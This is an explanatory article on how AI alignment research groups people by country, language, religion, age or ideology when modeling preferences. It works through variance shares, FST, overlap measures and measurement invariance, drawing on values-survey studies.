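# Country, language, religion, age or ideology: choosing how to group people when modeling whose preferences an AI serves

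## Where groups enter the making of an AI system

Pluralistic alignment is AI research on how to handle people's disagreements about how an AI system should behave. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to write from an enormous body of text, and its developer then trains it further on human judgments about which answers are good. People disagree, for example, about whether they want a chatbot's frank opinion on their divorce, or whether a religious turn of phrase is comforting or presumptuous.

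A developer with millions of users cannot study them one at a time, so developers and researchers sort people into groups and ask what each group prefers. The trait they sort by is the grouping unit, and a division of a population into non-overlapping groups is a partition. Country is the usual grouping unit, and the main alternatives are language, religion, age and political ideology. The choice of unit affects what a developer will conclude about the same person. A devout 60-year-old nurse in São Paulo is a Brazilian, a Portuguese speaker, a Catholic, an older woman and perhaps a conservative, and a developer would guess differently about the answers she would like depending on which label it used.

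### How people's choices train a model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." In one possible reply, the chatbot appeals to the love and support of the user's faith. In another, it mentions that healing takes time and doesn't bring up religion. A developer shows both replies to someone, who picks one. Preference data consists of many thousands of such choices, made by many people across many prompts.

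In the classic recipe the developer uses these choices to fit a second model, a reward model, which assigns every reply a score r. It works much like a chess rating. The chance that people choose reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score high, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot straight from the choices. The mathematics underneath is much the same.)

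Suppose 60% of people pick the secular reply and 40% the religious one. The score gap is then the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. A chatbot trained on these scores usually won't offer the religious reply 40% of the time. If it started out equally likely to write either reply, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the training optimum puts the odds at 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1 in favor of the secular reply. The 40% who prefer the religious reply then get it less than 2% of the time. This happens without anyone deciding to deny grieving believers that reply, because a single score per reply can't record that believers and non-believers chose differently.

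Problems can also arise before anyone chooses a reply. The replies usually come from a language model, and if the model never writes a religious one, nobody can pick it. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies to everyday prompts from 21 leading models, and on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned toward traditional values. Asking the models for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

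### Four decisions that involve groups

Groups enter when developers choose whose preferences to collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque choice of annotators can amplify bias in the model. For the Zhang study, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region (and on race in the United States). It did not match on religion or politics, so if religious people are less willing to answer polls, the matching does not correct for it. *PLURAL* (2026) is a dataset of about 500,000 artificial preference comparisons made from existing survey answers. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched on sex, age and education, so a religion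 followed by 2% of a country's people would have two respondents on average.

Next, the developer may tell the model that it is serving, for example, a Brazilian, a Hindu or a seventy-year-old. Wu and Bodhwani (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) warn that a model can respond to such a label with a stereotype or exaggerate a difference that real respondents barely show. A changed answer shows only that the label had an effect, so checking whether the change is accurate requires comparing the answer with what members of the group actually prefer.

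Then there is the matter of combining the answers. For a partition, Wu and Bodhwani write the population's answers as a weighted sum of the groups' answers:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer, and w_g the share of the population that belongs to group g. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose one country has nine times the population of another, and 30% of people in the larger country and 70% in the smaller prefer the religious reply. Weighting by population gives 34% support, while sampling 100 people from each country weights the two equally and gives 50%. The formula also fails when groups overlap, because it would count a Nigerian Muslim once as a Nigerian and again as a Muslim. Many datasets don't weight groups at all. HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores, which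 doesn't show whether they agreed on a middling score or split between high and low ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recounts that its makers later released the individual ratings.

The last decision is which groups to report results for, and a bad choice can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its average across everyone is 50%, which matches the actual average, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points in each group.

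In practice, researchers lean toward grouping people by country. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found 29 studies that clearly stated both what the model should do and whose preferences counted. A study could be counted under more than one reference group. Of the resulting entries, 17 used countries or regions, 14 used subgroups of any kind, such as those based on age, religion, party or gender, and 7 used an undivided population.

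A team can group people differently at different stages. It could recruit by country, label by religion, pool everyone's answers and report by age. But the first decision limits the later ones. If the team didn't ask annotators about their religious beliefs, it can't check later how the model treats believers.

### The surveys behind much of the evidence

Preference datasets are new, and few record much about the people in them. Much of what researchers know about disagreement between groups therefore comes from values surveys, in which samples of people from many populations answer the same questions about beliefs, morals and priorities.

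The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. The European Values Study (EVS) started the same year in ten countries. According to the European Values Study's *About EVS*, its founders' questions included whether Europeans shared common values and whether Christian values still permeated European life. The two now cooperate, with the EVS responsible for Europe and the WVS for the rest of the world. The European Values Study and World Values Survey's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* includes questions on whether abortion, divorce or taking a bribe is ever justifiable, whether men have more right to scarce jobs than women, and how far people trust strangers.

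The European Social Survey (ESS) runs every two years and asks about politics, immigration, wellbeing, religion and climate change. Its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, covered 31 countries (University of Latvia, *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available*, 2025). The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, asks about similar topics, but only in the United States.

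All four record age. They differ more on the other traits:

| Survey | Whom it samples | Minimum effective sample | Religion | Politics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Residents 18 and over | 1,200 per country; 1,000 in small ones, 1,500 in very large ones | Denomination, attendance, prayer, religiousness | Left–right position, party choice | Language of the interview |
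| European Values Study | Residents 18 and over | 1,200 per country; 1,000 in small ones | Denomination, attendance, prayer, religiousness | Left–right position, most appealing party | Language of the interview |
| European Social Survey | Residents 15 and over | 1,500 per country; 800 in small ones | Denomination, attendance, prayer, religiousness | Left–right position, party vote, closest party | Up to two languages spoken at home |
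| General Social Survey | US adults | One national sample | Denomination, attendance, prayer | Party identification, liberal–conservative position | English or Spanish interview |

("Effective" means after a discount for sampling designs that pick people in clusters.)

The three cross-national surveys cover residents of private households whatever their citizenship, which leaves out people in prisons, shelters and care homes. The World Values Survey (WVS) requires a translation only for languages that at least 15% of a country's people speak, while the European Values Study (EVS) sets the threshold at 5%. Someone whose first language is shared by 10% of the country may therefore have to answer the WVS in another language. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2022) sorts believers into eight broad categories, four of them Christian, and puts Buddhists and Hindus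 together under "Eastern religions". Survey teams are aware of the problem of small groups, and the European Values Study's *EVS 2017* included separate surveys of the Swedish minority in Finland and the Hungarian minority in Romania.

### Two ways to measure values

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz names ten basic values to describe what individuals care about: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Two axes summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change (independence and novelty) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to care for others. Samples from 67 nations fit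 this structure, although people differ greatly in which values they rank first. Through its eleventh round, the ESS measured the ten values by having respondents rate how much each of 21 imaginary people, described in short portraits, was like them. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the 20 shorter items that replaced the portraits from the twelfth round, and caution against comparing old and new scores directly.

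In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel describe two dimensions on which societies differ. The first, traditional versus secular-rational values, contrasts religion, national pride and obedience with secularism and autonomy. The second, survival versus self-expression values, contrasts order, economic security and conformity with participation, tolerance and trust. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the ten survey measures behind them, five for each dimension, including the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, general trust and willingness to sign a petition. In data from 43 societies, the two dimensions accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in a large set of questions. Dimensions that are prominent because they separate countries well will tend to make country look like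 a good way to group people, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a neutral measure when comparing country with religion or age.

### Why country became the usual unit

Convenience is much of the reason for grouping people by country. Survey teams sample country by country, so every file comes with national groups of a decent size and known quality. National averages are also easy to find. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places whole societies on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and anyone can download the scores. Law and commerce are further reasons to group by country, since parliaments legislate on speech and privacy for their own territory and companies launch products market by market.

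Sample size also matters. A simple random sample of 1,200 people estimates a national percentage to within about 3 points either way. A minority that makes up 3% of the population supplies about 36 of those people, and the margin for that group widens to 16 points. Pooling the same minority across thirty countries would give more than a thousand people, so such groups are small partly because the data was divided by country first.

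Inglehart and Welzel also make a substantive case for grouping people by country. They report that basic values vary far more between societies than within them, that most nationalities lie at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, and that countries keep their relative positions from one survey wave to the next (the correlations are 0.95 and 0.92). They find that nationality explains far more of the variance in these attitudes than education, occupation, income, gender or region. The result is meaningful, but the comparison leaves out religion, age, ideology and language.

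Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, studied the same two dimensions through chatbot replies and found substantial numbers of people in each of the four quadrants in all five countries. Some of that spread must be chance, because each participant saw only 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these dimensions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer can infer most of a user's preferences from their country.

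### Which disagreement matters

The choice of grouping unit depends on which disagreements matter and why, and people who argue for one unit or another often don't say.

It could mean the size of the disagreement. The best unit would then be the one with the largest between-group share, which is the fraction of all variation in answers that comes from differences between group averages. A developer who can give each group only one style of answer would want that share to be high.

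It could also mean that some people repeatedly get bad answers, which is a different problem. For example, a religious minority might make up 2% of the population, with 90% of its members wanting the religious reply to the grieving user, compared with 30% of everyone else. The gap is 60 points, yet splitting the minority from the rest accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Though that share is negligible, the difference may determine whether the chatbot is any use to members of the minority.

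The worry might instead be conflict between groups. People can disagree widely about how formal a letter should be without coming into conflict. A modest gap between two parties on abortion could do more damage before an election if a chatbot that both sides use seems to favor one of them. Values surveys are poor tools for measuring this risk because hostility between groups differs from the distance between their average opinions, though the joint EVS/WVS file includes questions on whether people trust those of another religion or nationality, and the ESS includes one on how close respondents feel to a party.

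## How disagreement is divided within and between groups

The between-group share is calculated from the variance, the usual measure of how spread out answers are. The variance is the average squared difference between each person's answer and the overall average. For a yes/no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of people who say yes. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when people split evenly.

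### Splitting the variance

Let x be one person's answer, m the average of everyone's answers, and m_g the average in that person's group. Then:

x − m = (x − m_g) + (m_g − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. The product disappears on averaging. Within a group the second bracket is the same for everybody, while the first averages to zero, because members above the group's average exactly offset those below it. That leaves:

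total variance = within-group variance + between-group variance

The within-group variance is the average squared distance of people from their own group's average. The between-group variance is the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average, weighted by group size. The between-group share is the between-group variance divided by the total variance.

In an invented example, two countries have 60 people each, and all 120 say whether they would want a chatbot's frank opinion on their divorce. In both countries 80% of secular people and 20% of religious people say yes, but country A is mostly secular and country B mostly religious.

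| People saying yes | Secular | Religious | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Country B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Both countries | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

The total variance is 0.25. Each country's average is 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.04, or 16% of the total. The averages for secular and religious people are each 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between these two groups is 0.09, or 36% of the total.

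The 40-point gap between the two countries comes entirely from their different mixes of religious and secular people. Secular people answer the same way in both countries, and so do religious people, so country adds nothing once religion is known. A researcher who had recorded only nationality might well attribute the gap to national culture. Country's 16% share of the disagreement also can't be added to religion's 36% to get 52%. Grouping people by both country and religion still gives 36%, because country's 16% is part of what religion already accounts for.

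### From shares to people served

A 16% share has more practical value than its size suggests. Suppose a developer can give each group only one kind of answer and picks the one the majority wants. With no grouping, either answer suits 60 of the 120 people, or 50%. If people are grouped by country, the chosen answer suits 42 of the 60 people in each country, or 70%, and if they are grouped by religion, it suits 80%.

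There is a formula behind these figures. Take two groups of equal size in which 1/2 + d and 1/2 − d of the people say yes. The between-group variance is d² and the total is 1/4, so the share s is 4d², and d is half the square root of s. The majority's answer suits a fraction 1/2 + d of each group, which means:

fraction of people suited = 1/2 + √s / 2

Because of the square root, even a share of 1% raises the figure from 50% to 55%.

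The formula holds only when one group is as far above 50% as the other is below it. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other say yes, about 6% of the disagreement is between the groups. Yes is still the majority answer in both, so it suits 80% of people whether or not the developer groups them. A difference between groups helps this developer only if it changes which answer is best.

### Two standard estimates

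Researchers rarely have whole populations to work with, so they estimate the share from samples. The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a model in which each answer is the sum of an overall average μ, a departure u that everyone in the group has in common, and a departure e of the individual's own:

x = μ + u + e

ICC = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

Here σ_u² is the variance of the group departures and σ_e² is the variance of the individual ones. The ICC is also the expected correlation between the answers of two people picked from the same group. It corrects for the chance differences between group averages that appear in small samples even when the groups are identical.

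The usual ICC estimator also treats the groups in the data as a sample from many possible groups, which matters when the data contain only a few. Two countries picked at random tend to lie closer to their own midpoint than to the average of all countries, so the estimator raises the ICC to correct for this. For the two invented countries, it gives about 0.26 instead of 0.16. With 60 countries, the adjustment is tiny.

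The fixation index (FST) takes a different route, through pairs of people:

FST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people picked from the whole population give different answers, and H_g is the chance that two people from the same group do. In the example, H_T is 0.5. Two people from the same country differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so FST is (0.5 − 0.42)/0.5 = 0.16, the same as the variance share. Unlike the variance share, comparing pairs also works for answers that have no average, such as whether a country's priority should be keeping order, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech, because it only requires checking whether two people gave the same answer.

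Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, use two ethnic groups, the Amhara and the Oromo, to illustrate the extremes of FST, the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. If two-thirds of each group think children should be obedient, knowing someone's ethnicity doesn't help predict their view, and FST is 0. If all the Amhara think so and none of the Oromo do, FST is 1. In World Values Survey data, they found that the average FST between ethnic groups within a country was only 0.012. Although this average is low, civil conflict was more likely where FST was higher. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 17% increase in the probability of conflict, while ethnic diversity by itself had no effect.

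Population geneticists developed FST to compare gene frequencies. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) applied it to culture by treating each survey question as a location in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. They calculated FST for each question and averaged the results, using answers from 170,247 World Values Survey respondents in 80 countries. Cultural FST was 0.026 between the United States and Canada, 0.150 between the United States and China, and 0.234 between the United States and Egypt.

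These distances don't lie along a single line. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, but further from each other (0.261) than from either of those countries. Within countries, the same method gave a mean distance between regions of 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. By this measure, India's regions differ from one another more, on average, than India as a whole differs from the United States (0.093).

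Muthukrishna and colleagues print two formulas that give different results when there are only two groups. The one given above yields 0.16 for the invented countries. Their formula for categorical answers divides by the number of groups minus one and yields 0.32. It would give 2 for two populations that disagree completely, although Muthukrishna and colleagues give the maximum as 1. If they calculated the published distances with the first formula, the American–Chinese distance of 0.15 is what a yes/no question would produce if 69% said yes in one country and 31% in the other. If they used the second, the percentages would be 64% and 36%.

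### What changes the share when nobody changes their mind

The between-group share depends on much besides people's opinions, including the number of groups. Splitting a group never lowers the raw share, and some of any increase is due to chance. If N people are sorted at random into k groups, the expected share is (k − 1)/(N − 1). For 120 people, that is 0.8% with two groups and 33% with forty groups of three. The ICC removes this chance component, but a finer partition may also pick up real differences that a coarser one blurs, so comparing 60 countries with three age bands still favors country.

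Comparing groups two at a time tends to lower the between-group share of variance. When groups are equal in size, a randomly chosen pair has on average only about half as much between-group variance as a large set of groups taken together. The between-group share for two countries is therefore not directly comparable with the share for sixty, even if both come from the same survey.

Countries differ most on religion and sexual morality and much less on economic matters, so if a questionnaire has more questions about God and abortion, a larger share of the disagreement will fall between countries. The questions in a values survey also may not resemble what people ask a chatbot.

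Random error in single answers lowers the between-group share. People misread questions, guess, or answer differently from one day to the next, which adds to the variance within groups without moving the group averages apart. If one answer in ten in the invented example were recorded as its opposite, religion's share would fall from 36% to 23% and country's from 16% to 10%, although nobody's opinion had changed. Religion's share would still be larger, but that might change if a survey measured one trait carefully and the other carelessly. Errors in recording who is religious, for example, would lower religion's share but not country's.

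Averaging answers over several questions, by contrast, raises the between-country share, sometimes by a lot. Suppose ten questions each have a between-country share of 10%, and countries differ in the same direction and by the same amount on all of them. If a person's departure from the national average on one question is uncorrelated with their departures on the others, averaging the ten answers cuts the within-country variance to a tenth and raises the share to 53%. If those departures correlate at 0.3, the share rises to about 23%. This is one reason why broad dimensions such as Inglehart and Welzel's can show larger national differences than single questions do. Cultural FST does not rise in this way, because it averages the questions' shares, not the answers. A developer choosing a general tone for a whole country might reasonably care about the averaged score, but the share for a single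 question is a better guide for one reply to one prompt.

### Recognizing a group from many answers

The same accumulation lets us identify someone's group from many answers that are each weak evidence. Imagine 100 unrelated yes/no questions, on each of which 55% of group A and 45% of group B say yes. Every question has a between-group share of 1%, and a guess based on a single answer is right 55% of the time. But members of group A say yes about 55 times and members of group B about 45 times, give or take 5. Guessing A for anyone with more than 50 yeses is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 such questions the same method would be right about 98% of the time.

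Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a classifier for each pair of countries on part of the World Values Survey sample and tested it on people left out of the training data. Using up to 189 answers per person, the classifiers distinguished Americans from respondents in another country with an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 50% by chance. With only ten questions about personal values, accuracy was still 73% for Americans and Japanese, 75% for Americans and Chinese, and 82% for Japanese and Chinese. Not all of the differences were small, and whether someone had signed a petition was the most useful single item in about half of the American comparisons.

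These results are about predicting a person's country from their answers, but a developer usually has to predict the answers from the country. Even when a group is very easy to identify from its members' answers, it can be a poor basis for predicting a particular preference. In the 100-question example, a developer who knows the user's group for certain still guesses any one answer correctly only 55% of the time.

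### How much groups overlap

Psychologists often describe a group difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) within the groups. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that d draws attention to the difference and hides how much the groups have in common. They propose reporting the overlap of the two distributions, which they call the percentage of common responses. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then:

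overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By psychologists' conventions, a small difference (d = 0.2) leaves an overlap of 92%, a medium one (d = 0.5) 80%, and even a large one (d = 0.8) 69%.

Overlap and between-group share describe the same gap. For two equal groups the share is d²/(d² + 4), which makes it possible to set the measures side by side:

| Between-group share | Yes/no question: percentage saying yes in each group | People suited by their group's majority answer | Rating scale: overlap of the two groups |
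|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 and 45 | 55% | 92% |
| 4% | 60 and 40 | 60% | 84% |
| 16% | 70 and 30 | 70% | 66% |
| 36% | 80 and 20 | 80% | 45% |

"84% of responses are shared" and "60% against 40%" can both fairly describe the same difference, even though the first sounds like near-agreement and the second like a divided public.

Hanel and colleagues applied the measure to 86,272 World Values Survey respondents from 60 countries, comparing groups two at a time on 22 scales that covered values, moral attitudes, trust and politics. Country separated people most, with an average overlap of 84% between countries, compared with 90% between religious denominations, 96% between age groups and 97% between women and men. But the seven denominations did not include a group for people with no religion, so the comparison misses the divide between believers and non-believers. It also does not measure how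 the traits combine, and country can look important because of who lives there, as the invented example shows.

Hanel and colleagues point out that overlap can be low even when the gap between groups is modest, if people within each group agree closely. Indians and Libyans share only 42% of responses on trust in science, yet typical respondents in both countries trust it. They therefore add a second measure, the absolute effect, which is the difference between the two groups' medians as a percentage of the scale's length. It is 37% for India and Libya. Hanel and colleagues count groups as more different than alike only when the overlap is below 50% and the absolute effect is above 50%. Just 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all between countries. Pakistan and the Netherlands were among the extreme cases, with almost no overlap on whether things like abortion and homosexuality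 are justifiable.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

All of these calculations assume that people who hold the same view give the same answer wherever they live. Measurement invariance is the technical name for this condition, and researchers usually test it with a model that links each answer to an underlying value:

answer = τ + λ × value + error

τ sets the level of the answers, and λ sets how closely they follow the value. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires the same set of questions to correlate with one another in every group. Metric invariance requires the same λ in every group, and scalar invariance also requires the same τ. Methodologists have traditionally required scalar invariance before anyone compares averages. If a translator picks a harsher word for "divorce" in one language, τ drops in that country, and its people look more traditional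 than they are.

Translation problems tend to favor country and language when grouping units are compared. If the shifts in answers caused by translation are unrelated to real differences, they add variance between countries but not within them. Comparing young and old people who answered the same questionnaire in the same language is safer, though they too may understand a question differently.

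Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that Inglehart and Welzel's two value dimensions existed as consistent sets of attitudes. A later pair that Welzel proposed did somewhat better, but neither pair seemed very comparable across countries outside a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. However, Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, pointed out that their test covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, and that three of those four zones had just one country each.

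Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones for Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, people's say in public life, and sexual and reproductive choice. The full index failed even the configural test, but the three questions about choice, which ask whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable, passed a less strict version of the scalar test across all the survey's countries. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so wording can't explain much of the best-known disagreement between countries.

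Welzel and his coauthors reject the standard itself. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) hold that an index can describe societies well even if individuals' answers to its questions don't correlate with each other. They judge an index by whether national scores relate as expected to other things, such as democracy. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) add that where nearly everyone says divorce is never justifiable, the answers bunch at the end of the scale and have little room to vary together with anything else. The index then fails the statistical test, even if people understood the question just as others do.

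The arithmetic is correct, and it means that a failed test doesn't prove a difference in meaning, but it doesn't prove that the meaning is the same either. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical methods exist for answers that bunch in this way. They also argue that the appeal to outside correlations is circular, because comparing those correlations across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. In two examples, they show that ignoring the problem can change the conclusions substantially.

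How much non-invariance matters in practice depends on the questions. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) compared simple national averages with scores adjusted for non-invariance, using measures of social and political trust from 546,954 European Social Survey respondents in 39 countries. The two were practically indistinguishable, although the simple averages could make the results look more certain than they were. The result is reassuring for comparisons of trust in Europe, but it may not hold for moral questions worldwide. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias from a mistranslated word, which shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

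### Response styles

People also differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. Some choose "strongly agree" where others with the same opinion choose "agree". Suppose that 70% of people in each of two countries agree with a statement and 30% disagree, but people in one country use only the ends of a five-point scale (5 and 1) and people in the other use only the milder options (4 and 2). The average ratings are then 3.8 and 3.4, and country accounts for about 2% of the variance, even though opinion is split the same way in both countries.

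Muthukrishna and colleagues dealt with this by merging "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", keeping any midpoint separate. This makes the two invented countries identical. But it also removes real differences in strength of feeling, and the results don't show whether a country is more liberal or its people answer more emphatically. For their ten value questions, Liew and colleagues instead measured each answer relative to the respondent's own average, which removes any real tendency to care more about everything. Preference data has less of this problem when developers ask people to choose between two replies than when they ask for scores, because a choice between two replies has no ends of a scale to favor.

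### From averages back to individuals

A perfectly measured difference between countries can still mislead a developer about the people in them. The ecological fallacy consists in taking a pattern among group averages and assuming that it holds among individuals. Suppose a developer finds that users in a more religious country ask for formal replies more often, and concludes that religious users like formality. The full data might look like this, with 100 people in each country:

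| Who wants formal replies | Secular | Religious | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less religious country | 28 of 80 (35%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 30% |
| More religious country | 16 of 20 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 60% |

People in the more religious country want formal replies twice as often as people in the other. Yet within each country, religious people are 25 percentage points less likely than secular people to want them. Something else about the more religious country, perhaps its customs of address, raises the demand for formality among everyone there. A chatbot that took a mention of church as a sign that the user wants formality would infer the opposite of the real pattern in both countries. Pooling the two countries hides the mistake, because 46% of all religious people and 44% of all secular people want formal replies. The developer can see the pattern only by comparing religious and secular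 people in the same country.

In values surveys, too, the parts of the emancipative values index correlate much more strongly among country averages than among individuals. Welzel and Inglehart attribute this partly to random error in people's answers. Sokolov counters that measurement error may also explain part of the strong correlation among country averages. Either way, it would be risky to infer from national averages that a user who accepts divorce also wants workers to have more say in their jobs.

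## Grouping people by country

How much disagreement falls between countries depends heavily on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, estimated the between-country share for 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). They used the intraclass correlation and the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty judges, recruited online and trained for the task, sorted questions into topics, and the averages for these topics differ more than threefold:

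| Topic | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Country did not account for more than half of the variation on any question. When half the countries lean toward yes on a yes/no question and the other half lean equally far toward no, a developer who ignores country gives 50% of people the answer they want. Giving each country its majority's answer raises that to about 78% if country accounts for 31% of the variation, and to 65% if it accounts for 9%. Country is therefore well worth knowing on questions about sexuality, though more than one person in five would still get the answer they didn't want.

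The share of disagreement that lies between countries can be low for two reasons. People may disagree little anywhere, as with the importance of family, which Palikot and colleagues found to be close to universal. Or they may disagree mostly with others in their own country, as they do about economic questions. The shares also depend on how the questions are grouped. In the survey's own classification, the share for economic values is below 10%.

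Palikot and colleagues repeated the calculation for 7 cultural zones, 791 regions within countries, and 3,524 cities, towns and villages. The topics came out in nearly the same order each time, with correlations above 0.92. This is good evidence that religion and sexuality divide people by place at every scale, but not that country is the right scale, because a correlation compares only the order of the topics, not the size of the shares. The choice of countries mattered more. When the researchers added the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries, the correlation with the original results was only 0.60.

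They offer three explanations for the pattern, all thought of after seeing the results, and none covers every topic. One explanation, that older parts of human life have had longer to diverge, fits religion and science but not the wide agreement about which qualities children should have.

Countries look more alike when researchers ask what people value in general instead of what they think about abortion or God. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of data, each with its own way of measuring values:

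- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who completed the Schwartz Value Survey
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, who answered a questionnaire made up of short portraits
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries, who took part in the WVS

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared by members of a culture but not by outsiders. Fischer and Schwartz also checked whether the agreement arose because people rated themselves against their neighbors, which would hide differences between countries, or because they used the rating scale differently. Neither explained the results.

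Students and teachers may be more alike across countries than the general population is, but the other two datasets don't have that weakness. A larger difficulty for a developer is that people can agree on general values and still want different answers. Two people who both put kindness above power may want opposite replies when they ask a chatbot about leaving a husband. Even the Fischer and Schwartz data had an exception, as expected. Palikot and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the variation in how much people value being devout is between countries.

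### What "80% within countries" refers to

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combines 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose work popularized national culture scores in management research. His framework measures culture on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (assertiveness and success over care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance. Across 32 countries and groups of countries, about 16–21% of the variation in these values lay between countries. Taras and colleagues conclude that roughly 80% lies within countries and that country is often a poor proxy for culture.

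Each data point behind the 80% figure was the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or the managers of a firm, so the figure doesn't describe variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues report that in Hofstede's original data, country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in individuals' answers. If that figure holds generally and researchers draw random samples of 100 people from each country, individual differences mostly cancel out in the averages, and country should account for about 81% of the variation among those averages. In the 558 studies, country accounted for at most 21%.

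Samples from the same country must therefore differ far more than chance would produce. Some of that difference is surely real, because factory workers sampled in the 1970s and graduate students sampled in the 2000s have lived different lives. Some of it probably comes from combining studies with different questionnaires and methods. Either way, the result describes how much samples from the same country can differ, so the 80% shouldn't be quoted as the share of disagreement among individuals.

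Taras and colleagues also tried other ways of grouping the samples. Occupation, divided into seven categories, explained about half of the variation in power distance, more than country did, and it also explained more of the variation in individualism. Country explained more of the variation in masculinity (18.5% against 12.8%), but they still judge occupation the more meaningful grouping there because its F-statistic is higher (18.3 against 6.2). The F-statistic adjusts for the number of groups in a way that favors groupings with few of them. This is sensible when testing for statistical significance, but it matters less to a developer who can handle 32 groups as easily as seven.

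Two other strong alternatives, economic freedom and long-term unemployment, each accounted for close to half of the variation in power distance, but both are characteristics of a country in a particular period. A developer who sorted today's users by economic freedom would still be sorting them by country, only into fewer groups. Age and gender did poorly, but the test of both was weak because Taras and colleagues had only each sample's average age and percentage of men. A sample that is half men can't show how men and women differ.

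They then used a statistical method that searches for clusters instead of testing predefined groups. It found at most eight clusters on any dimension. The four clusters for individualism were arranged mainly by personal and national wealth, with richer people more individualist.

### The defense of national culture

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, think these critics measure the wrong thing. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so variation among individuals can't count against it. They propose averaging people's answers to cancel random noise and arbitrary individual differences, leaving the nation's central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people toward a center as they grow up. In their view, regional, ethnic and religious subcultures also exert a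 pull but stay within the nation's orbit.

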